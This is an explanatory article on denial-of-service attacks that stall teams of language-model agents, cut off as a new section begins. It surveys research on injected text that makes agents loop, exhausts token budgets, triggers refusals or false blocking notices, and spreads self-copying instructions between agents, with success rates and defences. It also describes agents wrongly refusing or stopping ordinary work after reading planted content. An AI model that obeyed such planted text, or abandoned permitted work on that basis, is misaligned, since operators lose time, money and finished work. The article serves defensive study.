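# Denial-of-service attacks that stall teams of language-model agents

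## What does it mean to stall a team of language-model agents?

A denial-of-service attack on a team of language-model agents is an attempt to stop the team's work, slow it down, or make it cost more than the operator will pay. The attacker usually doesn't need access to the operator's computers. Planting text where the agents will read it, such as on a web page, can be enough if the text is worded to make them repeat themselves, decline to go on, or pass the job around without doing it. The operator loses time, money and the finished work, even if no data leaks and no answer is wrong.

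### How one agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts such a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function that the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. This definition follows a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes its final message, which can come after hundreds of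 tool calls.

In the basic loop, the model's own output determines when the job is finished, rather than a clock or checklist. That output depends on the text in the prompt, some of which strangers may have written, so an attacker may be able to stall the agent by adding text that keeps the model from ending the job.

Models process text as tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single call can use, including both input and output. The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history again each time, with the newest material at the end. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent over a conversation therefore grows quadratically. If the first prompt has $p$ tokens and each step adds $k$ more, the model processes $Np + kN(N-1)/2$ input tokens over $N$ calls. With a first prompt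 of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, that is 65,000 tokens for ten calls and 5.15 million for a hundred, or about 79 times as many.

Caching reduces the computation considerably. A provider can reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins exactly as the last one did, and Bolin writes that with such cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. But a tool server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and if the agent accepts the change, the earlier computation no longer matches and the model has to process the long prompt again.

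Resending the history also keeps planted text in every later prompt unless something removes it. Filling the context window may not end the run, because Codex, for example, replaces the history with a shorter version past a certain number of tokens and continues. Whether the planted text remains depends on what the shorter version keeps.

### A team of five

An agent team is a group of agents that pass messages or tasks to one another to complete one job. Suppose a small company asks a team to add euro prices to its invoicing program. One agent, the planner, splits up the job. The researcher finds out how a public exchange-rate service works, the coder writes the change, the tester runs it, and the reviewer approves the result or sends it back.

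The communication graph shows which agents may send messages to which others. In some teams all messages go through an orchestrator, which hands out the tasks and collects the results. In others the agents write directly to their peers. The invoicing team combines the two. The planner acts as orchestrator and exchanges messages with the other four agents, but the coder, tester and reviewer can also write to each other. The researcher writes only to the planner.

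Now suppose the researcher, looking for documentation, opens a page in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The researcher is then the entry agent, the first in the team to read the injected text. It cannot message the coder directly, but that protects the coder only a little. A message from another agent becomes more text in the receiving agent's prompt, so anything the researcher copies into its findings can reach the planner and, through the planner, everyone else. If the injected text also tells each agent to pass it on, one page could block the whole team.

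Agents that never see the planted text can also be delayed if they share something with one that does. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines attacks on guardrails, the separate checks that screen what agents read or do. In one of its set-ups, several workers under a supervisor shared a guardrail, and one poisoned worker took up more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time. The other workers queued for 113 to 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3%.

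### How planted text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary data. The exchange-rate documentation and the company's request both arrive in the researcher's prompt as tokens.

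Developers try to rank the material in a model's prompt. Codex labels parts of its prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each part should have, from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". Training can teach models to respect such a ranking, but NIST judged in 2025 that no mitigation then available protected fully against every technique. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks. Its 2026 guidance tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

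In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the system will read later, and the user is often the victim. The poisoned documentation page is an indirect injection, as are most plausible ways to stall someone else's team.

Web pages and documents are the most obvious way for an attacker to reach an agent. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents connected to online business software, treats every source that an agent reads as a channel that an outsider can write into, including email bodies, wiki pages and calendar invites. It cites a 2025 demonstration by the security group Aim Labs in which one malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without any action by the user. That attack hijacked the agent, meaning that it made the agent act for the attacker, but an email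 meant to stall the agent could arrive by the same route.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its tools. The agent reads tool descriptions to choose which tool to call, then reads the tool's reply. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) shows that the descriptions can be enough for an attack. Its attacker hides malicious tools among ordinary ones in a registry, and their visible text leads the agent to call them in a cycle. This is easier to set up than attacks that need an active opponent, because the tool server does not have to adjust its replies during the run.

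An attacker can tamper with the messages inside the team. Conventional distributed systems use cryptography to prove who sent each message. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agent teams typically have no such check and often establish identity by role descriptions and the flow of conversation. A false message can therefore pass for a legitimate task, and one agent can pose as another. If the coder receives a note that appears to come from the reviewer, it may have only the wording to judge by.

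The remaining possibility is that a team member is malicious from the start or has been taken over by an attacker. This seems unlikely in the invoicing team, where one company runs all five agents, but it is more realistic when agents from different organisations work together. In their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) single out this arrangement as considerably widening the attack surface. A hostile member doesn't need an injection to begin the attack, because the other agents already expect messages from it.

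### What the operator loses

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended. Availability, which denial of service attacks, means that authorised people can use a system when they need it. NIST's taxonomy for generative AI keeps this scheme but replaces confidentiality with "privacy" and adds a category for attacks that bypass restrictions on misuse. It describes an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions.

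The classic denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server's connections with a flood of traffic, but an attacker can stall an agent with very little. NIST lists three techniques that researchers had demonstrated by early 2025, all through indirect injection: a short instruction to complete a long or looping task before answering, a false statement that the model isn't allowed to use a certain tool, and a demand for output in a format that breaks the next step.

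An availability attack can leave the answer intact. *OTora* (2026) injects material that requires heavy reasoning, and in its experiments this increased the agents' running time more than tenfold while their answers stayed correct. A test that checks only the final answer would pass those runs, although anyone with a deadline would consider them failures.

The damage to a team takes four main forms: endless looping, refusal, circular delegation and exhausted budgets. In the invoicing job, they might look like this.

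| Outcome | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Endless looping | The researcher fetches the same documentation for the fortieth time and reports, again, that one more check remains. The coder has received nothing. |
| Refusal | After a minute the run ends with a message that the team cannot continue, for a reason that resembles a safety policy. The bill is small. |
| Circular delegation | The coder passes the task to the tester, the tester passes it to the reviewer, and the reviewer passes it back to the coder. The log grows and no file changes. |
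| Exhausted budget | Work seems to advance, slowly, until the account reaches its spending cap. With no cap, the euro prices arrive, correct, along with a bill many times the usual size. |

These overlap. A loop or a circle of delegation will drain a budget if nothing interrupts it, whereas a refusal may ruin the job while saving the operator money. The symptoms also do not prove an attack. A vague request or a broken tool can cause a team to loop without any attacker, and the operator will probably suspect a bug first.

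### Where the security community files the problem

OWASP's nearest category is "unbounded consumption". It covers applications that allow excessive, uncontrolled use of the model, so that attackers can disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model by querying it. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the category ranks sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, released in August. Infosecurity Magazine gives the same rank, up from tenth in the previous edition.

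Sixth place is weak evidence about how often this happens. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. Cyber Security News puts the number at 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, but it also reports that the incident data carried only about 25% of the weight and practitioners' votes made up the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributed the category's rise to the resources and costs that the problem demands. The ranking shows that practitioners take runaway consumption seriously, but it contains no count of stalled agent teams.

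The category also fits imperfectly. Romero (2026), in *LLM10*, explains the earlier edition's version as users submitting too many prompts, or prompts that are too long or complex. In the invoicing example, the user submits one ordinary request and the team's own agents generate the excess. OWASP's advice to limit how many requests a single source can make would help only if the operator also counted the calls the agents make for the user. Refusal fits even less well, because a team that gives up early consumes less than usual.

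In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is more relevant to teams of agents. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) summarises two of its entries as insecure communication between agents, where attackers forge or intercept messages, and cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads through the agents linked to it. A stall could spread from the researcher to the reviewer in either way.

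Threat lists for agent teams can still overlook availability. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) sorts 193 threats into nine categories, including data leakage, memory poisoning and trust exploitation, but has no category for availability. A generative model produced the initial list and an expert then reviewed it, so the omission may not mean much. Still, an engineer using the list to diagnose a stalled team would have to start with headings like "workflow architecture" or "timing and monitoring".

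## How can injected text keep a single agent from finishing?

The simplest way to stall an agent is to tell it to repeat what it has just done. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Breaking Agents* (July 2024) and described it as the first attack they knew of on the normal functioning of language-model agents. Earlier work had mostly tried to make agents do something visibly harmful, such as leaking data or moving money. Zhang's team borrowed the idea of denial of service, looking for ways to make an agent useless while each of its actions seemed harmless.

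The attacker can't see inside the model and doesn't know how the developers built the agent around it, but does know a few things the agent can do. These are usually easy to guess. For example, an email agent can presumably draft and send emails. The attacker tries to make the agent either repeat an action until it reaches the maximum number of steps its software allows, or carry out an irrelevant action instead of the task.

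### Orders, noise and bad examples

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods. In prompt injection, the attacker adds an instruction telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and either repeat its last action or perform an irrelevant one. With perturbed input, the attacker alters the user's request without adding such an instruction, hoping the agent will misread it. The attacker may paraphrase the request, swap letters for lookalike characters, or append a nonsense string that a search program has optimised against a different model. With misleading examples, the attacker shows the agent made-up exchanges in which every request is met with confusion, hoping the model will copy the pattern.

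Most of the tests ran in an emulator where a second language model played the part of the tools. It covered 144 test cases and more than 300 tools. These are the shares of tasks that the agents failed when the attacker was trying to make them loop:

| What the attacker did | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Injected an instruction to repeat | 59.4% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
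| Appended optimised nonsense | 15.5% | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrased the request | 14.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Swapped in lookalike characters | 15.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |

Garbling the request made little difference, except when optimised nonsense was used on Claude 2. An injected order to do something irrelevant raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate only to 26.4%, less than half the rate for an order to loop. Misleading examples didn't work at all when the researchers put them in the user's request to two working agents. In their intermediate reasoning, the agents set the examples aside and found the real request. The length of an injected instruction relative to the rest of the prompt didn't matter much, so its effect apparently depended on its meaning.

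All three models date from 2023, so these rates are not a guide to current agents. The scoring was also a little circular because the agent itself judged whether it had completed the task. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found few mistakes.

A more serious limitation for judging attacks by outsiders is that the injected text in the emulator was part of the user's own request. To compare other entry points, Zhang and colleagues built two working agents, one that handles Gmail and one that analyses data in CSV files (plain-text spreadsheets). When the order to loop came from the user, it succeeded in 90% of the Gmail agent's tests and 85% of the CSV agent's. It succeeded in 20% of tests when it came in an email, and never when it came in a data file, even if the file contained nothing else. The order to do something irrelevant succeeded in 60% of tests by email and in none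 by file. The researchers suspect that the email agent was more susceptible because it has to read text and act on it, whereas the CSV agent mostly deals with numbers.

They also planted false records in the agents' memory, but these had no effect. After a successful attack, the agent handled ten later requests normally, even though the attack remained in the conversation history. Planted text can therefore stay in the prompt for a long time without continuing to control the agent.

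### When one agent disrupts another

The same paper includes an early team experiment in which the attacker controls one agent and uses its output to disrupt another. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment only on the working Gmail and CSV agents, because they couldn't be sure that emulated tools would react as real ones do.

Among several Gmail agents, the order to loop succeeded in 30% of cases and the order to take an irrelevant action in 50%. In a chain where the CSV agent analysed a file and passed its results to a Gmail agent, which was supposed to report them to the relevant people, the success rates were 80% for looping and 75% for the irrelevant action.

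The CSV agent had ignored everything planted in its files, but in the second result the attacker had direct access to the agent. The attacker could therefore steer its output, which the Gmail agent received as part of its normal work. This means that an agent that resists an attack can still pass it on to an agent that doesn't.

For the invoicing team, this is closest to a case where an attacker already controls the researcher agent. It is weaker evidence about a poisoned web page, which would first have to get past the researcher. The chain was also only two agents long, so it can't show how far an instruction would travel in a larger team.

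### Persuading an agent that it hasn't finished

An order to repeat the last action has nothing to do with the task, so the model has some reason to ignore it. A subtler attack keeps the agent working on the task by persuading it that there is more to do. Xu, Zhu and colleagues named this attack termination poisoning in *LoopTrap* (May 2026).

Injected text can keep an agent from finishing by exploiting the model's judgment of when to stop. The software either infers that judgment from a final message, as Codex does, or asks the model whether the task is complete. A unit test or a person's approval would be harder to influence, but a test requires someone to specify in advance what counts as a correct result.

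Suppose the researcher in the invoicing team has found the address and format of the exchange-rate service. Normally it would report to the planner and stop. But the page it fetched also contains a passage about how thorough such research needs to be, and the software has added the entire page to the prompt. The passage makes the research look incomplete, so the model requests another search. The software adds the result to the prompt, but the passage is still there, and the model may request yet another search. If the passage sets a standard that no amount of searching can meet, more results won't make the research look complete.

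The attacker needs to control only one source that the agent will read. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of task but can't see the agent's standing instructions or watch the run, so must prepare the text beforehand. They measure the effect by comparing $T$, the number of steps in a normal run, with $T'$, the number under attack. An attack succeeds if $T' > \alpha T$ for a chosen threshold $\alpha$ above 1, even if the agent still answers correctly.

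The ten injection strategies fall into four families, and several are modelled on known human biases. The last column gives the average number of steps the agent took under each strategy, as a multiple of the steps it took on the same task without an injection.

| Family | How the text shifts the judgment | Steps relative to a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Progress manipulation | It gives a false measure of how much remains, adds new stages, or puts completion always slightly out of reach. | 2.11 to 2.51 |
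| Cognitive bias | It invokes a false authority, the effort already spent, or what experts supposedly do. | 2.23 to 2.56 |
| Task structure | It asks for checks on the checks, or makes each part of the task depend on another in a circle. | 1.99 to 2.12 |
| Reward shaping | It praises the agent for continuing, or awards a made-up score that could be higher. | 2.24 to 2.71 |

On average, praise was the most effective at keeping an agent from finishing. Circular dependencies were the least effective, although they look the most like a logical trap. These average differences are modest, and the differences between models are much larger.

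### How much longer the agents ran

Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times with each of ten strategies, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The injected text multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, raised that average by taking 3.08 and 3.50 times as many steps as normal. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took 2.08 times as many. The five newer models averaged about 2.0, but Grok 4 raised that figure considerably with 3.36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.95, Gemini 3 Pro 1.74, Kimi K2 Thinking 1.73 and GLM-5 1.31. The paper at one point calls Gemini 3 Pro the most resistant model, but its results by strategy clearly show that GLM-5 was more resistant. Some attacks reduced the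 number of steps, as when Kimi K2 Thinking finished in 0.89 times its usual number under circular dependencies.

The effect also depended on the type of task. False authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by 1.68 on mathematics, and praise multiplied it by 3.71 on history but by 1.68 on science. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the agent can verify that it is done. An agent that can check its calculation has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what it reads on a web page about completeness. A historical question may always have one more source, so a demand for more research sounds reasonable.

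That seems right to me as a mechanism, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

Each category contained only eight to ten tasks. Among the more resistant were general-knowledge questions, which cover broad factual recall, where an agent can't confirm an answer by calculation.

### Text written for one target

LoopTrap is a program that adapts the injected text to its target, whereas the fixed strategies used the same template against every model. It starts with eight short runs on trivial questions, four with an injection and four without, to find out which kinds of persuasion prolong the target's work. It then picks a strategy, has GPT-4o write three versions that fit the task, and tries the most promising one. If that fails, GPT-4o examines the run for a likely cause and writes another version. LoopTrap saves successful texts in a library for reuse.

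Adapting the injected text raised the average to 3.57 times the steps of a normal run. The fairest comparison is with the best fixed strategy for each model, which reached 2.61 under the same procedure, rather than with the 2.33 for all ten strategies. Adaptation made the most difference for Gemini 3 Pro. The fixed texts had added fairly few steps to its runs, but the adapted ones multiplied its steps by 4.31, more than for any other model. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest increases, at 2.61 and 2.49 times their normal steps.

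In one published example, GPT-4o had to find which two capitals in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are farthest apart, which normally took about six steps. A fixed injection added one step. An injection adapted to the question divided it into plausible stages, using the question's own terms, and the agent searched six websites for a table of distances before calculating them itself. It finished after 24 steps with the same answer. However, the fixed injection referred to the task by its file name instead of its subject, so some of the adapted injection's advantage may come from a weak comparison.

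Xu and colleagues also report that LoopTrap at least doubled the agent's steps in 86.3% of cases. Each case is a combination of model and task, and it counts as a success if any attempt worked within 20 rounds of up to three attempts each. An attacker who plants a single page for a stranger's agent to read wouldn't get up to 60 attempts. LoopTrap also learns from the agent's reasoning and actions in failed runs, which the attacker in their threat model can't watch as they happen. In practice, the attacker would have to rehearse on a similar agent first, which is feasible when the victim uses a widely available model but takes more work than writing one paragraph of injected text.

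Software simulated the tool replies by generating plausible results for each task. This avoided dead links and rate limits, but two runs of the same task might get different results. In one published pair of runs on the same question, the searches led one agent to the Tunguska explosion and the other to a propane explosion in Toronto, and the two gave different answers. Some of the extra steps in such a pair could come from the simulated results rather than the injection.

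The paper mentions a step budget for each run but doesn't give its size, so readers can't tell how often the limit cut a run short, which would make the reported averages too low. It also doesn't identify the model or task behind the highest figure, 25 times the normal number of steps. Xu's team describe the threat as unbounded computation, but the attacked agents in their detailed examples all finished, after 10 to 24 steps. The measurements are good evidence that planted text can make an agent take two to four times as long, but much weaker evidence that it can keep one running forever.

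### One long response or many short ones

Termination poisoning adds calls to the model, each of which can be ordinary. An older approach tries to make a single response as long as possible. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method of this kind, in which the attacker is a customer of a model service who looks for short prompts that produce very long responses. A search program sends the model a batch of 20-token prompts, measures the length of each response, and uses the most successful prompts to produce the next batch. For four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a search using about 10,000 tokens found a prompt that produced a response of 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in the tests.

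That maximum is also the obvious defence, because it limits the work each request can cause, however well the prompt works. But the combined load from many requests can still be too much. When Li and colleagues sent ten requests a minute to a small server with four consumer graphics cards, it slowed down even with responses limited to 256 tokens. A limit of 128 kept it stable, but few users would accept answers that short.

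An agent can generate the additional requests itself. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack on a single response with an attack on a whole run. If $M$ is the maximum output of one response, the first can use at most $M$ output tokens, while the second can use up to $nM$ over $n$ calls. The operator's limit on output length sets $M$ but does not restrict $n$, which needs a turn limit or some other control on the whole run.

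In one experiment, a malicious tool server withheld the real result until the agent had made a series of calls. Each call had to include a long, useless list of numbers, and the server rejected abbreviated lists. With responses capped at 16,384 tokens, the six models tested averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 output tokens per query, so even the lowest average required at least four responses. A comparison attack that lengthened a single response never averaged more than 13,053 tokens. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens with an honest server to 57,255 for the same queries, or 658 times as many. The agents still completed the task in roughly 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

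Those runs took place in a simulator, where the agents had little choice but to write out the lists. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tests a similar attack on a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with downloadable "skills". Here the agents could run code, and all three models tested avoided writing out some of the text, for instance by writing a short script to produce the list. This made the responses much shorter, but each additional call still sent the growing history back to the model.

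Gemini 2.5 Pro used 218,697 input tokens in the most demanding version of the attack, 16.4 times as many as for an ordinary request. It produced only 1,273 output tokens in the whole run, so a limit on response length would hardly have affected the attack. DeepSeek V4 Flash used 2.7 to 2.9 times as many input tokens as for an ordinary request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 3.8 to 5.1 times as many. In the run where Claude used the most input tokens, about 310,000, it failed to return the expected result.

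## How can refusals and false blocking messages halt work?

An attacker can also stall an agent by making it stop too soon. Developers train models to decline some requests, such as help with weapons or malware, and many add a separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker can trigger either safeguard by planting that kind of content in a page the agent needs for an ordinary job. This can end a harmless job even when the safeguard is working as intended.

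A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks harmless content, and an attacker who can reliably cause false positives can use them to carry out a denial-of-service attack. Security researchers have mostly studied the opposite error, the jailbreak, in which harmful content gets past a safeguard.

Work can halt when the model refuses a request, when an outside filter rejects it, or when the agent acts on a false notice that it must wait, lacks access or needs approval. A false notice can work without triggering any safeguard, as long as the model treats the restriction as real.

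### When the model declines

A retrieval system searches a collection for documents that resemble a user's question and passes the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding one "blocker" document to the collection can stop such a system from answering a chosen question.

The blocker document begins with the question, so the system retrieved it more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document makes the model refuse to answer. One version orders the model to ignore the other documents and reply with a set refusal. Another contains no order and is made by a search program, which starts with 50 meaningless tokens, tries 32 random replacements for one token at a time, and keeps whichever brings the system's answer closest to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the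 system uses, but has to ask it the question roughly 5,000 times to make an average blocker.

The researchers tested six small open models from 2023 and 2024, giving each model five documents, of which at most one was hostile. The optimised blockers prevented answers to 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. Direct orders reached 90% in some set-ups, but their success depended on the excuse the model was told to give. In one set-up, Mistral 7B gave up in 82% of cases when told to say it lacked information, but in only 21% when told to say the content was harmful. Part of the effect therefore has little to do with safety training.

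Larger models were harder to stop. Blockers made for the small models prevented answers to between 0% and 13% of questions on eight larger or commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o prevented an answer to one question out of ten.

Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to stop, which would make sense if the attack exploits caution. The evidence is thin because the comparison covered three models and other safety benchmarks didn't show the same pattern.

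An optimised blocker would be hard to use against the invoicing team. The attacker would have to guess how the researcher agent words its search, because rewording the question cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%. The optimised text is also gibberish, which a simple statistical filter can detect.

An attacker could more plausibly trigger a refusal with content that a safeguard should catch. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a small set of tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 read program code containing planted material. Legal threats, false comments and strings related to weapons of mass destruction had no effect, and the model recognised such text as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. It did refuse when the code contained functions that worked like actual malware. When part of the file was also deliberately hard to read, the model classed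 the whole file as malware and wouldn't read further.

If that result holds more widely, alarming words alone no longer stop current models, but working malware may still do so. The model would be right to object to the planted function, and its only mistake would be abandoning the work around it. This threatens the coder more than the researcher, because the coder may have to read other people's code.

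### When an outside filter rejects the request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked Llama Guard, Meta's family of models that label a conversation safe or unsafe. Their search program starts with an openly harmful request that the filter would block. It then swaps and deletes words to find a short string that no longer resembles the original request but still triggers the filter.

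Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of harmless requests when they included strings made only of English words and averaging 30 characters. The search for these strings used the filter's internal parameters, which an attacker could realistically obtain because anyone can download the filter. Without the parameters, the success rate was still about 85% when the string came at the start or end of the request.

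The search without internal access never blocked more than 15.5% of requests to GPT-4o, but that figure isn't comparable because for GPT-4o the researchers counted refusals by the model itself. An operator who puts a small, public filter in front of a strong model may therefore be adding the part that attackers can most easily use to block requests.

In these experiments, the attacker altered the user's prompt template, the saved text that a program wraps around each request. The researchers mention that an attacker could also use a file that an agent adds to its prompt, but they didn't test this. The attack worked best on short requests, and the longest they tested were about 3,000 characters. An agent's full history is usually much longer, although a filter that screens each tool reply separately would process shorter texts.

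*From Shield to Target* describes an attack that turns a filter against its users by keeping the filter busy rather than by triggering rejections.

### When the agent believes a false notice

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, with text injected into the tools' replies. Most of its injections try to hijack the agent, but the researchers also tested five meant only to make GPT-4o stop. One told the model to stop, and another consisted of swear words. Two gave it an unwelcome task, either solving a captcha or sending someone an offensive email. The last was a legal warning claiming that the tool's reply contained illegal material and could lead to a felony charge.

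Of the five texts written to stop the agent, the captcha and the legal warning most resemble false blocking messages. None of the five derailed the agent noticeably more often than an ordinary hijacking attempt did. GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% during the hijacking attempts, so the five texts lowered its completion rate by roughly 19 percentage points at most.

None of AgentDojo's five denial-of-service attacks included an instruction to wait for approval or a claim that the agent had lost access, so AgentDojo gives no success rate for such messages. The false tool ban on NIST's list suggests that they can work, and the Telephone Loop attack on agent teams uses a forged account notice.

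The program running an agent enforces a genuine approval step independently of the model. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the program pauses the run before a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects the call. If an agent reports that it is waiting for approval but the program has no pending request, the agent has probably read a false notice or misread a real one.

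### What the program receives

Developers' documentation shows how easily a refusal can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, there are three forms:

| Source of the refusal | What the calling program receives |
|---|---|
| A safety classifier intervenes during the response | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category and an explanation |
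| The input fails a validation check | An error |
| The model itself declines | Ordinary text |

An operator who monitors only errors will miss the cases in the first and last rows. They will see a failed check on the input or final output in OpenAI's kit, because it throws an error and halts the run. The program throws no such error when an agent acts on a false notice. The agent ends its turn with a message that it is waiting, and the program records a normal response.

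### One refusal in the invoicing team

Suppose the researcher opens a documentation page that contains planted malware, and a classifier ends the researcher's turn. The software between the two agents determines what the planner receives. If the software throws an error and nothing handles it, the planner receives nothing and the run ends. If the software forwards only the researcher's text, the planner may get half a sentence or an empty report. If it forwards the stop reason too, the planner can retry, reassign the work, pass the refusal on as a result, or stop.

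Retrying after a refusal may achieve nothing. Anthropic warns that continuing with the same history brings more refusals, and that sending the same request to the same model usually does too. Without a limit on attempts, one page that triggers a refusal can keep an agent retrying indefinitely. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's guide, the operator also pays for each attempt's output up to the refusal. Clearing the researcher agent's history helps only if the agent doesn't open the same page again.

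The planner could give the research to the tester instead, but if the tester runs on the same model and finds the same page, it will probably stop too. If the planner attaches the page for reference, the malware enters the planner's own prompt, and the planner may refuse on its next turn. Since the planner hands out the work, that would halt the team even if the coder and reviewer had never seen the page.

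If the refusal is passed on, the coder receives a message that the exchange-rate service is off limits for safety reasons. The message contains no malware, so it shouldn't trigger a classifier. But the coder might believe it and refuse too, or guess the service's address and write code that fails the tester's checks.

If the planner simply stops, the attacker has halted five agents with one refusal.

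The team can keep working if the planner excludes the page and asks the researcher for another source. The team could also send the request to a different model, though that model would still read the planted text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says another Claude model can usually answer a request that a classifier has declined, and Anthropic's interface can make that second attempt automatically.

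### What researchers have measured in teams

None of the studies above tested that sequence experimentally. The sequence combines documentation about single models with reasoning about how a planner would respond. The evidence is better for one step, the spread of a refusal from one agent to the rest.

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, ran teams of three to six GPT-4o agents on science questions and short programming tasks. An attacking model intercepted the messages sent to one agent and fed that agent reasons to refuse, revising them after each exchange. Across 32 combinations of software, task and communication graph, the team's final answer was a refusal in 64% to 99% of cases.

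The eight results for each type of graph average as follows:

| Communication graph | Teams that ended in refusal |
|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent writes only to the next | 92% |
| Complete, where every agent writes to every other | 90% |
| Tree, where lower agents report to higher ones | 83% |
| Random connections | 78% |

Discussion among the agents gave little protection. In one test with a complete graph, the attacker got the team to give a wrong answer in 44% of cases but to refuse in 95%. He et al. suggest that honest agents can notice and challenge an altered answer, whereas persuading a team to refuse is relatively easy.

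This attacker has far more power than someone who plants a web page, because it can read the conversation and adapt to it. The teams also followed fixed patterns of discussion, with no orchestrator that could exclude a source and reassign the work. The results support the idea that one persuaded agent can lead a team to refuse, but they can't show how often a planted page would persuade the first agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses the same attack to test a defence, so it doesn't measure this either.

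### Loosening the safeguard or isolating the item

Making a safeguard less sensitive reduces false stops but lets more real harm through. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences, one of which randomly altered the input, on the filters they had attacked. Both reduced the attack's success, but the defended filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack, which made them useless.

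Stopping the whole agent at the first sign of trouble can help an attacker who only wants to halt its work. In one AgentDojo experiment, a detector aborted the run whenever it found a likely injection in a tool's reply. This cut successful hijacks to about 8%, but GPT-4o completed only 21% of tasks under attack, compared with 50% without the detector.

Another defence had the agent choose its tools before reading any outside text, so that an injection couldn't make it use others. Successful hijacks fell to 7.5%, and the agent still completed 56% of tasks under attack. At least in this 2024 test, limiting the agent's tools prevented hijacks about as well as aborting the run, and let the agent complete many more tasks.

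An orchestrator can handle a refusal by removing the item that caused it and continuing. OpenAI's kit already allows this for some tools. According to the security company Arcjet, a check on a tool's reply can replace the reply with a message instead of throwing an error. But the orchestrator has to know which item to remove, and a refusal that gives only a policy category doesn't identify the page. If the research agent reads each page in a separate model call, a refusal shows which page caused it, and the other pages remain usable.

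Even with isolation, an attacker can still remove a source from the job. If the poisoned page is the only documentation for the exchange-rate service, the team can't finish the euro prices without it, and someone at the company will have to look at the page and decide what to do.

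## How does a self-copying instruction block a whole team?

In the refusal experiments by He and colleagues, an attacking model had to keep rewriting one agent's messages while the team talked. An attacker can avoid that work with a self-copying instruction, which tells each agent that reads it to send the same text to the others.

The best-known attack of this kind is CORBA, short for "contagious recursive blocking attack". Zhou, Li and colleagues published the current version of their paper, *CORBA*, in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The first version dates from February 2025, and the tests use models from around that time.

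### What counts as blocked

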